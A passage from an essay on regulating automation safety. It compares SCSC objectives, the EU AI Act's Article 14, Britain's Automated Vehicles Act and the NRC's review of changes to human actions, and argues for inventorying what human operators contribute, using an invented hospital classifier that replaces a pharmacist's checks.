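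Another objective is that safety-related demands on people should be "reasonable". The club suggests using task analysis or FRAM to identify those demands. Either method could reveal the pharmacist's unwritten contributions if an analyst applied it to the old job, but the club suggests them for identifying what the new system still requires of people.

Unlike SACE's activities, the club's objectives continue after deployment. They include monitoring for new hazards and preventing updates that make a system worse. One suggestion is to test each update on a fixed set of situations and reject it if it falls below a minimum standard in any of them. Waymo's August 2025 software, which sometimes drove away from stopped school buses, would have failed such a test if the set had included a bus that the car seemed to be blocking. The club acknowledges that performance in rare situations is harder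 to protect. An inventory of what drivers do would be a good place to look for such situations.

The club's working group, SASWG, issued a fourth version, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4*, in 2024. According to its abstract, it leaves out matters best handled by an organisation as a whole, such as staff competencies, as the 2022 version did. This is a sensible way to keep guidance short, but somebody else then has to watch for deskilling.

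### What the law asks for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. These duties now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

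Article 14 does not require a hospital to find out what its pharmacists did before it introduced a classifier. Suppose the invented hospital's classifier counted as high-risk. The hospital could meet much of Article 14 by giving a pharmacist a screen showing the classifier's decisions, some training in automation bias and a button to stop it. If no pharmacist then read the orders the classifier cleared, the pharmacist's notes to the nurse and phone calls to the doctor would still be missing.

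An operator who can override a machine may not do so in time. The operator in Uber's test car had a steering wheel and a brake pedal but did not use them soon enough to prevent a crash. A regulator could reasonably ask for evidence that oversight is effective, and seeded tests, which plant problems for the operator to catch, would supply it.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead compares automated vehicles with human drivers. It requires the government to write a statement of safety principles. These principles aim for automated vehicles to achieve a level of safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers", and for roads to be safer overall than they would be without these vehicles.

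A careful and competent driver is a harder standard to meet than an average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes is relative to average drivers, so it wouldn't by itself show that the cars meet the British standard. The standard is also useful for examining incidents like the one in Santa Monica, because we can ask what a careful driver would have done.

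But much depends on how officials apply it. If they treat the level of safety as one overall figure, a specific weakness might not show up in it, just as the school-bus violations don't show up in Waymo's crash rate. If they apply it to particular situations, somebody will have to decide which ones and will need to know what careful drivers do in them.

A law that only requires a comparison can push people towards an inventory, because they have to say what they are comparing. Germany commissioned its inventory of train drivers' tasks partly because European rules allow such a comparison. EASA's study of smaller airline crews also began by comparing them with today's two-pilot crews. But requiring a comparison doesn't guarantee a good inventory, as the German researchers' reliance on written rules shows.

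### How the US nuclear regulator reviews operators' work

A nuclear plant's safety analysis relies on certain human actions. It may assume, for example, that an operator will open a particular valve within 20 minutes of an alarm. Process engineers similarly give operators credit for responding to alarms, but a nuclear plant's owner may need permission from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before changing an action that the analysis relies on. A federal regulation sets the criteria for when the plant needs this permission, as the industry body NEI (2024) explains.

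The NRC's *Guidance for the Review of Changes to Human Actions*, last revised in 2007, describes how the commission's staff carry out the review. They put the most effort into the actions whose failure would do the most harm. When a plant submits risk calculations, they follow four steps to decide how thorough the review should be. The last column below applies the same steps to the invented hospital.

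| Step | What the NRC's reviewers do | At the invented hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The whole change | Estimate how much the new equipment and the new human actions together raise the frequency of core damage or a large release | Errors reaching patients rise from 30 to 51 |
| 2. The human action | Calculate what would happen if the action always failed, and how much of the total risk involves its failure | If the pharmacist's check always failed and nothing replaced it, 300 errors would reach patients, ten times as many as before |
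| 3. What the numbers leave out | Ask about past problems, automation, training, teamwork, communication and working conditions | Who now tells the nurse how to give the drug? |
| 4. The decision | Combine the answers and choose a high, medium or low level of review | A thorough review of anything that replaces the check |

The second step uses two measures, which an invented plant can illustrate. In a million years of operation, the plant would have nine core-damage accidents whatever the operators did. It would also have 100 emergencies that lead to core damage unless an operator takes one particular action, which fails one time in 100. The expected total is 9 + 1 = 10 accidents. If the action always failed, there would be 109, so its "risk achievement worth" is 109 ÷ 10, or about 11. Its "Fussell-Vesely importance", the share of the risk that involves its failure, is 1 ÷ 10, or 10%.

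If the analyst was too optimistic and operators actually fail one time in 20, the total becomes 14, the first measure falls to about 8, and the second rises to 36%. Reviewers use whichever measure ranks the action higher, so a wrong estimate of human reliability is less likely to put an important action in too low a category. This is a practical answer to the complaint that nobody can reliably estimate human error.

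For actions in the high category, the review covers how the plant has divided work between people and machines, the tasks, staffing, equipment, procedures and training, and it includes staff interviews. The plant also has to test the new arrangement with the people who will do the work, usually in its training simulator, and with more than one crew because crews differ. Actions in the medium category get a shorter review that includes a walk-through with at least one real crew. For actions in the low category, reviewers mostly confirm that the category is right.

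High-level actions also need a plan for monitoring people's performance afterwards, including evidence that operators have kept the necessary skills. Article 14 has no comparable check for deskilling. Reviewers also can't base the final decision on the risk calculation alone, so they consider whether barriers remain independent and whether defences against human error are still in place. An analyst at the invented hospital who asked whether the classifier and the nurse were independent would have been close to finding the problem.

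The NRC has a broader model for reviewing how plants are designed for the people who run them. Its staff assess twelve elements, from the division of functions to the monitoring of performance after the plant opens. The sixth is to identify the most important human actions, design the plant to make errors in them less likely, and help plant staff detect and recover from any errors that occur. *Important Human Actions for Advanced Reactors* (2025) describes this element and links it to the 2007 guidance.

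### Running the review in reverse

*Proposed Approach for Reviewing Changes to Risk-Important Human Actions* (Higgins and O'Hara, 2000) uses the example of a plant that wants to replace an automatic action with a manual one. The current guidance keeps that emphasis. It has plants look for new actions, actions that people will perform differently, and actions that will become more demanding, but it has no heading for actions that people will stop performing. If a plant automated a valve, reviewers would look at the equipment and any new work for the operators, but this guidance wouldn't prompt them to ask what else operators used to notice on their way to open it.

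Adding "removed actions" as a heading would be simple, and some of the existing questions would work under it with little change. For example, reviewers already ask whether one operator now does what two or more used to do. Uber needed to ask this when it took the second person out of its test cars.

The calculations are harder to transfer. Every US nuclear plant has a detailed model of how accidents could develop that engineers have refined for years. When reviewers have to estimate an action's importance themselves, they can start by assuming that an action missing from all the available models is probably not significant. That may be reasonable at a reactor, but a hospital has no such model, and if somebody built one, it would probably leave out the pharmacist's notes.

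The NRC's staff can also use a ready-made list of actions that tend to be important in each type of reactor, though the guidance warns that an action missing from the list may still be important. A health regulator could publish a similar list for hospital pharmacies, based on thorough inventories from a few hospitals. Other hospitals could then check which items applied to them and add their own, which would take much less work than starting from nothing.

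A ranking by ratio can mislead even when the numbers are good. At the invented hospital, losing the notes on cleared orders raises the number of errors that reach patients from 51 to about 60 a year. The notes would rank low because that ratio is only 1.2, compared with 10 for the pharmacist's check, but they would still prevent about nine harmful errors a year for very little money. The ratio is much more useful for deciding what to investigate first than for deciding what the hospital can do without.

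Checking what the human contributed matters more as regulators rely more on models. PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide* reports that the commission issued guidance in June 2026 for newer plants whose licences are based more heavily on probabilistic risk assessment. If that assessment omits a human contribution, reviewers will need another way to find it.

### Should an inventory be compulsory?

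The most obvious objection is that a full inventory takes too much work. It involves interviews, observation and at least two analysts, and a small hospital buying a classifier may have nobody who can do it. But a first version could consist of five 90-minute interviews, which take less than eight hours of experts' time, though the analyst will need much longer to prepare and write them up. How much more to do could depend on the risk, as it does in the NRC's review, which also warns against spending too much effort on actions of little significance. A supplier that sells the same classifier to 200 hospitals could do most of the work once, leaving each hospital to check its own wards.

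Some automation also seems to have been safe without such a check. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) points out that systems such as London's Docklands Light Railway, whose trains run without drivers, have good safety records. But they run in controlled surroundings, where barriers keep people off the tracks and signals control the traffic. The designers made some of a driver's work unnecessary by removing the hazards. An inventory for such a railway could mark those contributions "no longer needed" and be fairly short. A car on an ordinary street has no such protection, and the same paper describes the surroundings of newer autonomous systems as significantly more challenging.

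A more serious problem is that a list can look complete when it isn't. Once a regulator requires a list, some companies will write down whatever is easiest to defend. A manager who sees 40 contributions, all ticked, may conclude that nothing else can be lost. People might then look less hard for losses after deployment than if there had been no list. An organisation might also avoid recording a contribution it didn't intend to replace, because the record would look bad in court after an accident.

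This is a good argument against treating an inventory as proof of safety, but a weaker one against making an inventory, because an organisation without one also assumes that nothing important will be lost and leaves no record of that assumption for anyone to challenge. A rule could reduce the danger by requiring evidence of how people looked as well as what they found: whom they interviewed, how far two analysts' lists overlapped, and what the organisation will monitor in case they missed something. Similarly, the Safety-Critical Systems Club already expects developers of highly critical systems to have very strong reasons for not using a plausible technique, so a reviewer could ask why they did not interview the operators.

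The objection with the most at stake is that requiring a check could delay deployment. If a new system is safer, more people are killed or injured for every month spent on paperwork. By Waymo's figures, human drivers would have about 31 more injury crashes than its cars over ten million miles in the same areas. Holding back such a service to complete a list of drivers' minor courtesies would be hard to justify.

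But this argument assumes that the new system is safer, and developers may believe that because of the same comparison that hides the loss. The hospital in the invented example believed it for that reason, and waiting would have protected its patients. Developers also usually have months or years to interview operators while they build the system, so the work need not add much time at the end.

If evidence of a benefit is already strong, a regulator could approve the system for a limited period and require the inventory during that period. When the NRC's reviewers assess a temporary change, they similarly consider how long it will last as well as how much risk it adds. At the invented hospital, using the classifier means 21 more errors a year reach patients, so a one-month trial would add about two. The hospital could avoid these by having the pharmacist keep reading every order during the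 trial.
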